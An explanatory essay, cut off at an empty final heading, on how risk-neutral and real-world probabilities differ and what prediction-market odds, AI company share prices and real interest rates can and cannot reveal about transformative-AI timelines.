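# Risk-neutral and real-world probabilities in market signals about AI timelines

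## How a market price differs from a probability

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because investors have money at stake on when, or whether, it arrives, economists and forecasters have tried to infer investors' expectations from market prices such as prediction market odds, AI companies' share prices and government bond interest rates. Each of these prices reflects both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much they would value money if it happened. Finance therefore distinguishes two probabilities. The real-world probability, p, is how likely investors think the outcome is (finance texts call it the physical probability). The risk-neutral probability, q, is calculated from prices by treating investors as if they did not care about risk.

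Suppose a contract pays one unit of consumption (a fixed basket of goods) if transformative AI arrives by a set date, and nothing otherwise. Someone indifferent to risk and to waiting would pay exactly p, the probability that it arrives by then. Most people aren't indifferent, because an extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has little than to someone who has plenty. Economists call the value of one more unit marginal utility. *Financial Markets and the Real Economy* (Cochrane 2008) compares it to hunger, because it measures how much a dollar found on the street would help rather than total happiness. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), is how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. In the formula economists use most, marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power −γ.

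Marginal utility enters prices through the stochastic discount factor, written M. For a given future outcome, M is the value today of one unit of consumption in that outcome, per unit of the outcome's probability. In the textbook model it equals marginal utility in that outcome divided by marginal utility today, times a factor slightly below one for impatience. The price of any asset is then

price = E[M × payoff]

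where E stands for the average over all outcomes, weighted by p. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from this equation, which requires only that traders have no way to make a riskless profit from nothing.

The AI contract pays one if AI arrives and zero if it does not, so its price is p × E[M | AI], where the second term is the average of M over the outcomes with AI. Turning this into a probability takes a yardstick. The natural one is a safe bond, which pays one unit on the same date in every outcome and so costs E[M]. Dividing the first price by the second gives

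q = p × E[M | AI] / E[M]

The risk-neutral probability q is the real-world probability p reweighted by the value of money in each outcome. Bauer and Rudebusch (2015) explain in *Optimal Policy and Market-Based Expectations* that q can be high because the outcome is likely, or because investors worry a lot about their finances if it happens.

The term "risk-neutral" describes a way of interpreting prices, not the attitudes of the people who trade. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015), in *Misspecified Recovery*, call the risk-neutral investor "fictitious". The analyst imagines someone who discounts all of tomorrow's outcomes equally, then works out what that person would have to believe for the observed prices to make sense. The analyst can always do this, however cautious the real investors are.

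### One belief, two prices

Suppose investors put the chance of transformative AI by the date at 20%, γ is 2, and consumption stays the same if AI does not arrive. If consumption doubles in the AI outcome, marginal utility is a quarter of its level without AI. Ignoring impatience, the AI outcome then contributes 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the price of the safe bond, and the other outcome contributes 0.80. So q is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%.

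If the investor who sets the price still believes the probability is 20%, but AI would cut their consumption by a fifth, their marginal utility in the AI outcome rises to 1.56 times its former level, and q is 0.3125 / 1.1125, or about 28%. The price is now above the investor's belief instead of below it, because this investor is poorer in the AI outcome and will pay extra for a claim that pays out then.

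An outside observer has to use the same arithmetic in reverse, to infer the belief from the price. For γ = 2, the table shows the price implied by a belief of 20% and the belief implied by a price of 20%.

| Investor's consumption if AI arrives | Marginal utility, relative to no AI | q when p is 20% | p when q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 0.01 | 0.2% | 96% |
| Doubled | 0.25 | 6% | 50% |
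| Unchanged | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth lower | 1.56 | 28% | 14% |

The same pattern holds for other numbers. In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) proves that in a one-period economy with risk-averse investors, q is higher than p in every outcome where consumption is below some cutoff, and lower than p in every outcome above it. The size of the gap depends on how risk-averse investors are. With γ = 3 instead of 2, q in the doubling case is 3%, and Ross notes that estimates of risk aversion for the economy as a whole range from two or three up to 500, depending on the model and the data.

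It is also unclear which row of the table applies, because a technology that makes the world richer may not enrich the people whose trading sets a given price. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the possibility that the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose trading sets the price of safe bonds lose income. Total consumption could then rise while those households behave like the investor in the bottom row.

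### Outcomes in which money is worthless

The extreme case of the table's top row is a world of unlimited abundance. If everyone can have whatever they want, one more unit of consumption is worth nothing, so M is zero. M is also zero if humans go extinct, because nobody is left to spend the money. A claim that pays only in one of these outcomes therefore has a price of zero today, however likely investors think the outcome is.

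In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the same paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call extinction "doom" and paradise "bliss". In their model, both affect prices only through the date after which owning assets stops mattering, so an investor who became convinced that extinction was coming would bid the same for every asset as one who became convinced that paradise was. They conclude that asset prices offer "no hope" of telling the two apart.

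If AI wrecked the economy but left survivors whose bonds still paid, those payments would be very valuable to them, and M would be very high. Insurance against catastrophe should therefore become more valuable as the catastrophe gets worse, except in the case of extinction, where it is worth nothing because no policyholder is left to collect.

When the probability of an outcome that makes money worthless rises, all claims that pay on the same date in the remaining outcomes lose value in the same proportion, so the ratios between their prices don't change. Andrews and Farboodi show that such ratios, which include q, depend only on beliefs about the outcomes in which M is above zero. If investors see a 20% chance of doom or bliss, a 10% chance of a milder transformation that leaves their own consumption unchanged, and a 70% chance of no transformative AI, they put the total chance of transformative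 AI at 30%. But the contract costs 0.10 and the safe bond costs 0.80, so q is 12.5%.

The level of the bond's own price does respond. In this example a 20% chance that money will be worthless takes a fifth off the price of the bond. Bond traders usually quote the yield instead, the annual return to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until it pays. For a bond that pays in h years,

yield = E[M]^(−1/h) − 1

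so a lower price means a higher yield. Spread over ten years, the 20% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points a year. Expected riches work in the same direction, since they also lower E[M]. This is the basis of the argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish that low interest rates point to long AI timelines.

The yield in that formula is a real interest rate, meaning the interest rate minus expected inflation, because the bond pays in goods. Ordinary government bonds pay in money, which loses value to inflation. The closest traded equivalent to the theoretical safe bond is an inflation-linked bond, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so its yield is a real interest rate. In the US, these bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). They are an imperfect substitute because, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, the inflation adjustment is not exact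 and a government can default.

Trading conditions also move these yields. Bauer and Rudebusch describe how, in the fall of 2011, investors fleeing the European debt crisis bought ordinary US Treasury bonds rather than TIPS, which are harder to sell quickly. The gap between the two yields for the period five to ten years ahead, which analysts commonly read as expected inflation, fell by more than a percentage point. Meanwhile, actual inflation was rising and long-run inflation expectations in surveys held steady.

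### Recovering beliefs from prices

Prices reveal only the product of M and p, so finding p requires knowing M. In Ross's stock market example, option prices imply a higher risk-neutral probability of a 25% fall in the S&P 500 within a month than the historical record suggests. Either investors expect more crashes than occurred in the past, or they will pay heavily for protection against one, and option prices alone can't be used to tell which.

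Economists usually get around this by estimating p from the history of returns and inferring M from the difference, or by assuming a formula for investors' preferences. Ross's recovery theorem was meant to require neither past returns nor a specific formula. It assumes that the economy moves among a finite number of states and that we know the prices, in each state, of claims on every state one period ahead. Each price equals the impatience factor, times the ratio of marginal utility in the later state to that in the earlier one, times the real-world probability of the move. These equations alone have too many unknowns, but the probabilities of all possible moves from any given state must add up to one, which adds just enough equations to determine the unknowns. The solution comes from finding an eigenvector of the table of prices, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem of matrix algebra guarantees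 that only one eigenvector has all positive entries, apart from scale.

A two-state economy illustrates Ross's procedure. Marginal utility in a slump is twice that in a boom, and the impatience factor is 0.95. Each period, the chance of moving from boom to slump is 10%, and the chance of moving back is 50%. In a boom, a claim on a boom next period costs 0.855 and a claim on a slump costs 0.19. In a slump, the same claims cost 0.2375 and 0.475. The boom prices imply a risk-neutral probability of a slump of about 18%. Ross's procedure uses only the four prices to recover the actual probability of 10%, along with the marginal utilities and the impatience factor.

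The theorem holds under three conditions: traders cannot make riskless profits, every state is reachable from every other, and M depends only on the economy's starting and ending states. Ross shows that if the interest rate is the same in every state, the method returns q, which implies that investors are risk-neutral. In his model where consumption can grow without limit from any level, the solution is not unique, and the average growth rate cannot be determined from prices.

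Borovička and colleagues argue that this second failure applies to many of the cases economists care about. Starting from any set of beliefs, one can change the probabilities, make an offsetting change to M, and fit the same prices exactly. Ross's conditions select one candidate from this family. They show that this candidate generally combines investors' beliefs with the compensation investors demand for long-run risk, and that it matches their beliefs only if M has no permanent random component. That condition holds in Ross's leading case, where consumption always returns to a fixed trend. It fails when shocks to consumption are permanent, and it can also fail when investors care today about how their longer-term prospects change.

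This objection seems decisive for transformative AI. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be a clear case of a permanent shock to consumption, so the theorem fails here. The older method also fails. Stock returns have a long history from which to estimate the adjustment between p and q, but transformative AI would happen only once, so there are no past arrivals to compare with past prices. The adjustment therefore has to rest on an assumed value for γ and a guess about how rich or poor the investors who set the price expect to be. The table above shows how much the result depends on that guess.

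### The case for using q as it stands

Some economists think that policymakers, at least, should not try to strip out M. In *Optimal Outlooks*, a speech he gave as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Kocherlakota (2012) argued that policymakers should base their outlook on risk-neutral probabilities rather than statistical forecasts. A dollar of benefit is worth more in a deep recession than in an equally likely boom, and q, unlike a statistical forecast, reflects this difference. In his view, a central bank with an inflation target should therefore set policy so that risk-neutral expected inflation equals the target.

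Feldman, Heinecke, Kocherlakota and colleagues (2016) prove a formal version of this in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*. If households can trade claims on every possible outcome, a policymaker who weights costs and benefits by q makes the same choice as one who maximises households' welfare. Feldman and colleagues consider the risk premium, the part of an asset's expected return that pays investors for bearing risk, useful because it shows how much households dread each outcome. Critics had complained that it contaminates market measures of expectations.

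None of this makes q a better forecast. In the slides for his speech, Kocherlakota (2012) considered the common question of whether risk-neutral probabilities predict better than statistical models, and answered that it is the wrong question for policymakers to ask. But predictive accuracy does matter to anyone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive, so they still need p.

The argument has limits even as policy advice. Bauer and Rudebusch object that many households own no stocks or bonds, that foreign central banks and other outsiders help set US asset prices, and that no market exists for some important outcomes, such as the unemployment rate. Armenter (2015), in *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions*, sets these practical worries aside and finds a theoretical problem. Prices measure the value of a little more consumption, which can be a poor guide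 to a large yes-or-no choice.

Armenter gives the example of a dam in a place with a 5% chance of heavy rain. Without the dam, households consume 5 in dry weather, but a flood would cut that to 1. With the dam, rain brings a large harvest and raises consumption to 10.5, while construction costs reduce dry-weather consumption to 4.5. With γ = 1, building the dam raises expected welfare. But households that expect the dam also expect to be rich when it rains, so claims on consumption in rainy weather are cheap, and a planner who relies on those prices concludes that the dam is not worth its cost.

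Extinction is the extreme case of this problem. Claims on consumption after extinction have a price of zero because money would be useless, so a planner who weighted outcomes by q would give no weight to the death of everyone alive.

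## Reading prediction markets and share prices

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, which holds a US federal licence, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, handle most of this trade. Both treat a price as a probability, so a contract that costs 12 cents implies a 12% chance. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Financial Prediction Markets* that this reading ignores interest and risk. It also ignores disagreement. The formula linking p and q assumes that investors share one belief, but people on a prediction market often trade because their beliefs differ.

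### Prices and average beliefs

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how far a price can be from the average belief. In his model, traders are indifferent to risk, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Anyone who thinks the event more likely than the price implies puts their whole budget into "Yes", and everyone else puts theirs into "No". If "Yes" costs 33 cents and "No" costs 67, a dollar buys about three "Yes" contracts but only one and a half "No" contracts. Every "Yes" needs a matching "No", so about twice as much money must be on "No". We can infer from the price only that about a third of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 33%.

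If those people believe 34% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the average belief is about 11%. If they are certain of the event and everyone else believes 32%, the average is about 55%. In general, at a price B the average belief can lie between B² and 2B − B². For a 12-cent contract, the range is 1.4% to 22.6%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that these wide bounds come from assuming that people stake everything they have. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of γ = 1. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is b then buys

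y × (b − price) / (price × (1 − price))

contracts, where a negative number means a bet on "No". Since the size of the bet is proportional to the gap between belief and price, the bets on each side balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Other degrees of risk aversion break the exact match. But when beliefs are spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price usually stays within about one point of the average.

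Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried the model on the 2004 US presidential election. The day before the election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. They worked out several distributions of beliefs that would fit both facts, and the average belief was close to 55% in all of them.

Manski accepted the result for logarithmic utility but maintained that a price generally depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The approximation is worst when beliefs are far apart and when the price is near zero or one, and both conditions are likely for contracts on AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist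 expected it after 2070.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argued that supporters of prediction markets had only ever claimed that prices predict events well, which is a claim about the prices' track record.

### How often the prices are right

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, checked 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts were overpriced. People who paid less than ten cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit. This pattern, also known from horse racing, is called the favourite–longshot bias. Ignoring fees,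 a 60% loss on five-cent contracts would mean the events happened about 2% of the time.

The evidence from Polymarket is weaker. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below ten cents lost 19% of the money spent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Weighting each contract equally reduces the loss to 6%, and weighting each group of related contracts equally turns it into a 4% gain. In the technology category, these contracts lost about 20% whether weighted by money spent or equally by contract, though the interval for the loss per dollar again includes zero.

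These errors are tiny in absolute terms. Across all cheap purchases on Polymarket, the average price was 0.23 percentage points above the share that paid out. An error of that size matters a lot when trying to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, though hardly at all when judging whether an event is unlikely.

Neither dataset includes many prices set years before the event. The Kalshi prices come from the final ten days, and the Polymarket returns include only markets that had settled by March 2026. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the two platforms, also cautions that pooling topics can hide large differences in accuracy. Accurate prices on elections and basketball are therefore limited evidence that a contract on AI in 2030 is priced accurately.

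### Traders with another stake in the event

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the event changes traders' wealth only through the bet. This is approximately true of most prediction markets. Who wins an Oscar, for example, does not change how much a dollar is worth to someone betting on it, so the risk premium is negligible and the risk-neutral probability q is close to the real-world probability p.

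Gómez-Cram and colleagues make the same case for Polymarket contracts on whether a company's quarterly earnings will beat analysts' forecasts. The result mainly affects one firm, so investors can diversify the risk away, and the typical contract lasts about a week. Someone who believes the chance is 60% and demands a 20% annual return would pay 59.7 cents for a ten-day contract that pays $1. In their sample of 299 contracts, the average price a day before the announcement was about 70 cents, and 74% paid out.

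A contract on transformative AI may run for years, and nobody can diversify away a change to the whole economy. Traders may therefore pay less or more than their probability estimate implies, depending on whether they expect AI to make them richer or poorer.

Today's traders may not make this calculation. The median transaction in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data was $35, and someone who bets $35 for fun is probably not thinking about their lifetime consumption. In theory the adjustment applies to small bets too, but in practice it would probably matter more if large investors began using these contracts to hedge.

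### The cost of locked-up money

The price of a long contract also reflects the interest traders give up. If a contract settles in five years, the platform pays no interest on stakes, and money elsewhere earns 5% a year, then a dollar paid at settlement is worth 1/1.05⁵, or about 78 cents, today. If the true chance of the event is 2%, "No" is worth 0.98 × 78, or about 77 cents, and "Yes" is worth about 1.6 cents.

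A trader who puts the probability at 2% will therefore buy "Yes" only below 1.6 cents and "No" only below 77 cents, which requires a "Yes" price above 23 cents. When "Yes" trades between 1.6 and 23 cents, they do better by leaving their money in the bank. If a few enthusiasts push "Yes" up to 15 cents, traders who put the probability at 2% have no reason to push it back down.

The gap is about 22 cents wide whatever the trader believes, because its width is one dollar minus today's value of a dollar paid at settlement. For unlikely events, nearly all of the gap lies above the true probability, so prices tend to overstate how likely those events are. Bürgi and colleagues describe earlier research on InTrade, a defunct prediction market, that found this pattern in contracts far from closing but no significant error in those close to it.

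Interest on stakes narrows the gap. Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket began paying holders in some long-dated markets about 4% a year. If stakes earn 4% and money elsewhere earns 5%, the 22-cent gap shrinks to about five cents.

### Contracts on AGI

The contracts closest to transformative AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks. One Polymarket contract pays if OpenAI announces before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. On 3 June 2026 it cost 12 cents, and total trading had reached only $78,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. By contrast, Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article for The Information, that bets on the release of a new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week.

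The interest traders forgo by locking up their money explains little of that 12-cent price. With seven months left and 5% interest available elsewhere, someone certain that OpenAI would make no announcement would bet against one at any price above about three cents. But there was so little trading that correcting a wrong price would have earned very little, so informed people had little reason to try.

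Kalshi has a broader contract on whether any company will announce AGI. Its rule, reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and excludes phrases such as "near-AGI". That undated listing showed prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031. According to the rule in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI alone also depends on an announcement by the company.

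These prices depend on whether a company announces AGI. A company might declare AGI early to help sell a product, or avoid the term because it is worried about regulators. Chow and colleagues instead define transformative AI as technology that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Someone could be almost sure that a company will announce AGI by 2030 and still think 30% growth very unlikely. Employees who know what their company is about to announce also have an advantage in these markets, and Drew reports that companies are scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

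Resolution rules that tracked transformative AI more closely would bring back the risk premium. An announcement might barely change anyone's finances, so the price of a contract that pays out on one could be close to a real-world probability. A contract that paid only if world growth exceeded 30% would be a much better measure of transformative AI, but traders' consumption might be very different in that world, so the risk-neutral probability q could be far from the real-world probability p.

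### Bets on extinction and forecasts without bets

No rule can make a contract on human extinction work, because a claim that pays only after extinction is worthless today. A "No" share pays out in every world where the contract settles, so it is equivalent to a safe bond.

Two people can still bet on extinction if one pays the other up front. Suppose someone who doubts extinction pays $100 today to someone who fears it, and the second person repays $200 in ten years if humanity survives. With 5% interest elsewhere, $100 would grow to $163 in that time, so the second person gains on average if the chance of extinction is above about 19%. The bet is a loan at 7.2% a year, and the lender has to trust that a borrower who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay it.

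Metaculus is a forecasting website that takes no bets. Its users submit probabilities and later receive scores under a rule that gives them the best expected score for reporting what they believe. Users don't have to lock up money, and their scores don't depend on the value of a dollar in each outcome, so there is no risk premium to remove.

Forecasters, however, have a weaker incentive than traders to be accurate. They compete mostly for points and reputation, with cash prizes in some tournaments, and cannot make a fortune by correcting a forecast they know is badly wrong. Gómez-Cram and colleagues note that respondents to investor surveys similarly do not have to act on what they say, and that earlier research found only a weak link between stated expectations and portfolios. Scores don't solve the extinction problem either, because forecasters receive them only if humanity survives. Someone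 who cared only about points would therefore always report a chance of extinction near zero.

### Why an AI company's shares might be expensive

Investors have far more money in the shares of AI companies than in contracts about AGI. But a share has no fixed payoff, which adds another unknown. The examples below use γ = 2. The last column is the product of the chance of transformative AI, the share's payoff, and the investor's marginal utility relative to a world without AI.

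| Chance of transformative AI | Share's payoff if it arrives | Investor's consumption if it arrives | Amount added to the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | Doubled | 0.5 |
| 5% | 40 | Doubled | 0.5 |
| 5% | 6.4 | A fifth lower | 0.5 |

An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether it reflects a high probability, a large payoff, or demand for insurance. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, add that buyers may hope to sell at a higher price later. Any test of whether AI shares are overpriced also tests the analyst's model of what they should cost, so a high price by itself proves neither a bubble nor a belief in transformative AI.

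Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are an ambiguous signal of AI timelines, for several reasons. The most important, in their view, is that extinction would make shares worthless, so hope of AI-driven growth raises prices while fear of AI-driven extinction lowers them. Even if AI goes well, its makers may not keep the profits. OpenAI capped investors' profits when the paper was written, and a government might nationalise a company with technology that powerful. The winner may also be a private company whose shares the public can't buy.

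Their last reason concerns discounting. Suppose AI doubles both everyone's consumption and the stock market's total dividends. With γ = 2, each dollar is then worth a quarter as much, so the doubled dividends are worth half as much as the original dividends would have been without AI. News that AI is coming would therefore lower the market, and a company's dividends would have to more than quadruple for its share price to rise.

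The result reverses when γ is below one. In this simple model, 1/γ is also the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move consumption from one date to another when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1 from mortgage data, which would make share prices fall strongly on news of faster growth, but note that finance papers typically assume a value above one. (Their draft states the general condition the wrong way round, although this example has it right.)

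### AI shares as insurance

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models the insurance motive. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it. This cuts that investor's consumption by a quarter. With γ = 4, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to them. AI companies' dividends grow 3.2-fold in a singularity and other companies' by only 20%, so AI shares pay most when the investor most needs the money.

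In this model, if the chance of a singularity is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares at 13.3 times. At 0.1% a year, the multiples are nearly equal, at 10.4 and 9.8. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the multiples in the 1% case fall to 20.5 and 12.0. A chance of 1% a year is about 10% over a decade, so AI shares can trade at twice the multiple of other shares even when investors think a singularity within ten years is unlikely.

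In Chen's model, much of the gain from AI goes to founders and private shareholders, and everyone else can protect themselves only partially, by buying listed AI shares. Most of the premium on those shares would disappear if the public could buy the private stakes. Chow and colleagues worried that private ownership could keep good news about AI out of public share prices, but in Chen's model it raises them.

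Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from an outline. The human-written preface lists several flaws, including an incorrect proposition about when households would block AI development, though the share-price results do not rely on it. The paper's evidence is a larger weakness. It notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but many NASDAQ companies are not AI companies, and part of the rise reflects higher earnings. The paper also does not show that people who fear for their incomes are buying AI shares for protection.

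### What companies' spending implies

Investment by AI companies also reflects expectations, because managers must expect enough revenue to justify the spending. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. If the equipment lasts five years and companies want a 10% return, the 2026 spending has to bring in about $200 billion a year. Spending $1.6 trillion every year would eventually require about $2.1 trillion a year in revenue.

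World output is more than $110 trillion, so even the larger sum is less than 2% of it. Growth of 30% would add over $30 trillion in a year. Companies could justify the planned spending by expecting AI to become a very large industry, without expecting anything close to transformative growth. The spending gives only a lower bound on what they expect, since shortages of electricity and chips may stop even the most optimistic managers from building faster.

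## The argument from low real interest rates to long AI timelines

The best-known attempt to infer AI timelines from market prices uses government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued from four premises:

1. Transformative AI would bring either explosive growth, meaning at least 30% a year, or human extinction.
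2. People who expect either outcome save less, which raises long-term real interest rates.
3. Prices already reflect the information available to investors. This is the efficient market hypothesis, the "EMH" of the title.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low.

If all four are true, transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. The only alternative the authors allow is that markets are wrong. They estimate that investors could then make at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

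The fourth premise was clearly true at the time. Chow and colleagues report that the 30-year US real rate was still below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year, and ended the year at 1.6%. The 10-year rate also ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% a year. At that rate, lenders get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lend.

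### From growth to interest rates

The second premise rests on the idea that people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. Someone who expects to be rich next year has little reason to save now. If most people feel this way, borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings. When growth is certain, the bond-pricing formula reduces to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in the paper's data never went above 5%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 2% annual chance of extinction adds about two percentage points to the real rate.

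Companies' demand for capital may also raise rates. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that borrowing to build data centres was probably already doing so.

Nobody is certain about future growth, however. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var, the rule becomes

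r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

The last term reflects precautionary saving, the money people put aside in case things go badly. Suppose γ is 2 and news about AI raises mean growth from 2% to 4%, which adds four points to the real rate. If the same news widens the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 15%, the change in the last term subtracts about 4.4 points, so the rate falls slightly overall.

With that much uncertainty, consumption would fall by a tenth or more in about one year out of six. Uncertainty about how good AI will be does not lower the rate by itself. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues point out that news always raises the rate if it raises consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none. Precautionary saving can therefore reverse the result only if people think AI might make them poorer.

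### The evidence from past growth

The same paper tests whether real rates rise with expected growth. It compares 10-year growth forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters with two measures of the 10-year real rate. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which only some countries issue. The other is the yield on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, from a dataset covering 89 countries. Both measures correct for default risk. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rises, on average, when expected GDP growth is one point higher.

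| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All eight coefficients are positive and statistically significant. Results for expected consumption growth are similar, and the average coefficient across all the regressions that use changes is 0.53. In the simplest model, this coefficient is an estimate of γ. A value of 0.53 would imply that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% raises real rates by about 15 percentage points, which is half the rise assumed in the authors' example but still far outside historical experience.

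The authors dropped observations in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so the 15-point figure extrapolates from small changes to a 28-point change. In the regressions on changes, growth forecasts explain at most 10% of the variation in rates. The paper describes a further test, based on patent announcements, that could show whether growth expectations cause the change in rates, but it gives no results, only the words "In progress".

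The December 2024 version of the paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, says in its abstract that higher growth expectations raise long-term rates. The latest version dates from June 2026, and its central claim is the same, according to a one-sentence summary in Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*. Andrews and Farboodi report that it finds a positive link between growth and medium-term real rates, where earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative one. They add that its appendix lists several models in which faster growth from AI would leave yields flat or lower them.

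### How much a probable transition would add

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is sure of 30% growth. If a transformation is only probable, yields move much less, because they depend on the risk-neutral expectation of growth, as Chow and colleagues note. That expectation gives little weight to outcomes in which people are rich.

Suppose investors see a 50% chance of ten years of 30% growth and a 50% chance of ten years of 2% growth. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, the correct 10-year yield is about 12%, far below the 33% that the Ramsey rule gives for the average expected growth rate of 16%. A bond payment is worth almost nothing to investors in the fast-growth outcome, so they value the bond at about half its price if slow growth were certain. Even faster growth in that outcome could not push the price below half.

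The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much any given probability can raise a bond's yield. A chance p that AI makes the bond worthless to its holder before it matures in T years adds −ln(1 − p)/T to the yield. If the payment keeps some value, the yield rises by less. The table illustrates the limits for two maturities.

| Chance that AI arrives before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 30-year yield | Most it can add to a 10-year yield |
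|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 0.96 points | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

Nobody can observe what the yield would be without AI, and economists cannot estimate it to within a percentage point. The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. If it would have been 0.6% in a world where AI was impossible, investors could have put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 26%, but if it would have been 1.6% anyway, they put the chance at zero. During 2022 alone, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, the 30-year real rate rose by more than 1.6 points, which is as much as a 38% chance of transformative AI could add.

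Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines. If investors had believed at the end of 2022 that AI had a 50% chance of making bonds worthless within ten years, the AI-free 10-year real rate would have had to be about −5%. That is hard to believe, so the evidence supports the post's claim that markets were rejecting timelines of under ten years. It supports the claim about 30 to 50 years much less strongly. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Chow and colleagues use as a benchmark, gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Investors who agreed with it would have added at most about one percentage point to a 10-year yield and a little over two to a 30-year yield.

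Halperin now describes the argument more narrowly. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded in March 2026, he called it "a simple gut check" that rules out only the most extreme growth over a short horizon. He said that even 5% growth, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that a much larger acceleration in 20 years was plausible.

### New goods

The second premise also assumes that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that this need not happen if growth brings new products. More of the same food and clothing is soon worth little, but a treatment that added decades of healthy life would give even a rich person a reason to want more money. People who expected such products might save as much as before, or more, to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*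 (2025) made a similar objection to the interest-rate argument, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

Chow and colleagues accept that real rates could stay unchanged even if investors expected explosive growth, either because of new goods or because people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. They reply that expecting extinction would still raise rates in both cases. On this view, low rates would be evidence that investors do not expect extinction, but would not be evidence against their expecting explosive growth.

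Their regressions are also a partial answer to this objection. Past growth brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and real rates still tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The objection succeeds only if new goods make up a much larger share of growth from AI than they did of past growth. That is possible, since a technology that speeds up research might change what people can buy more than how much they buy.

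### Who prices the bonds

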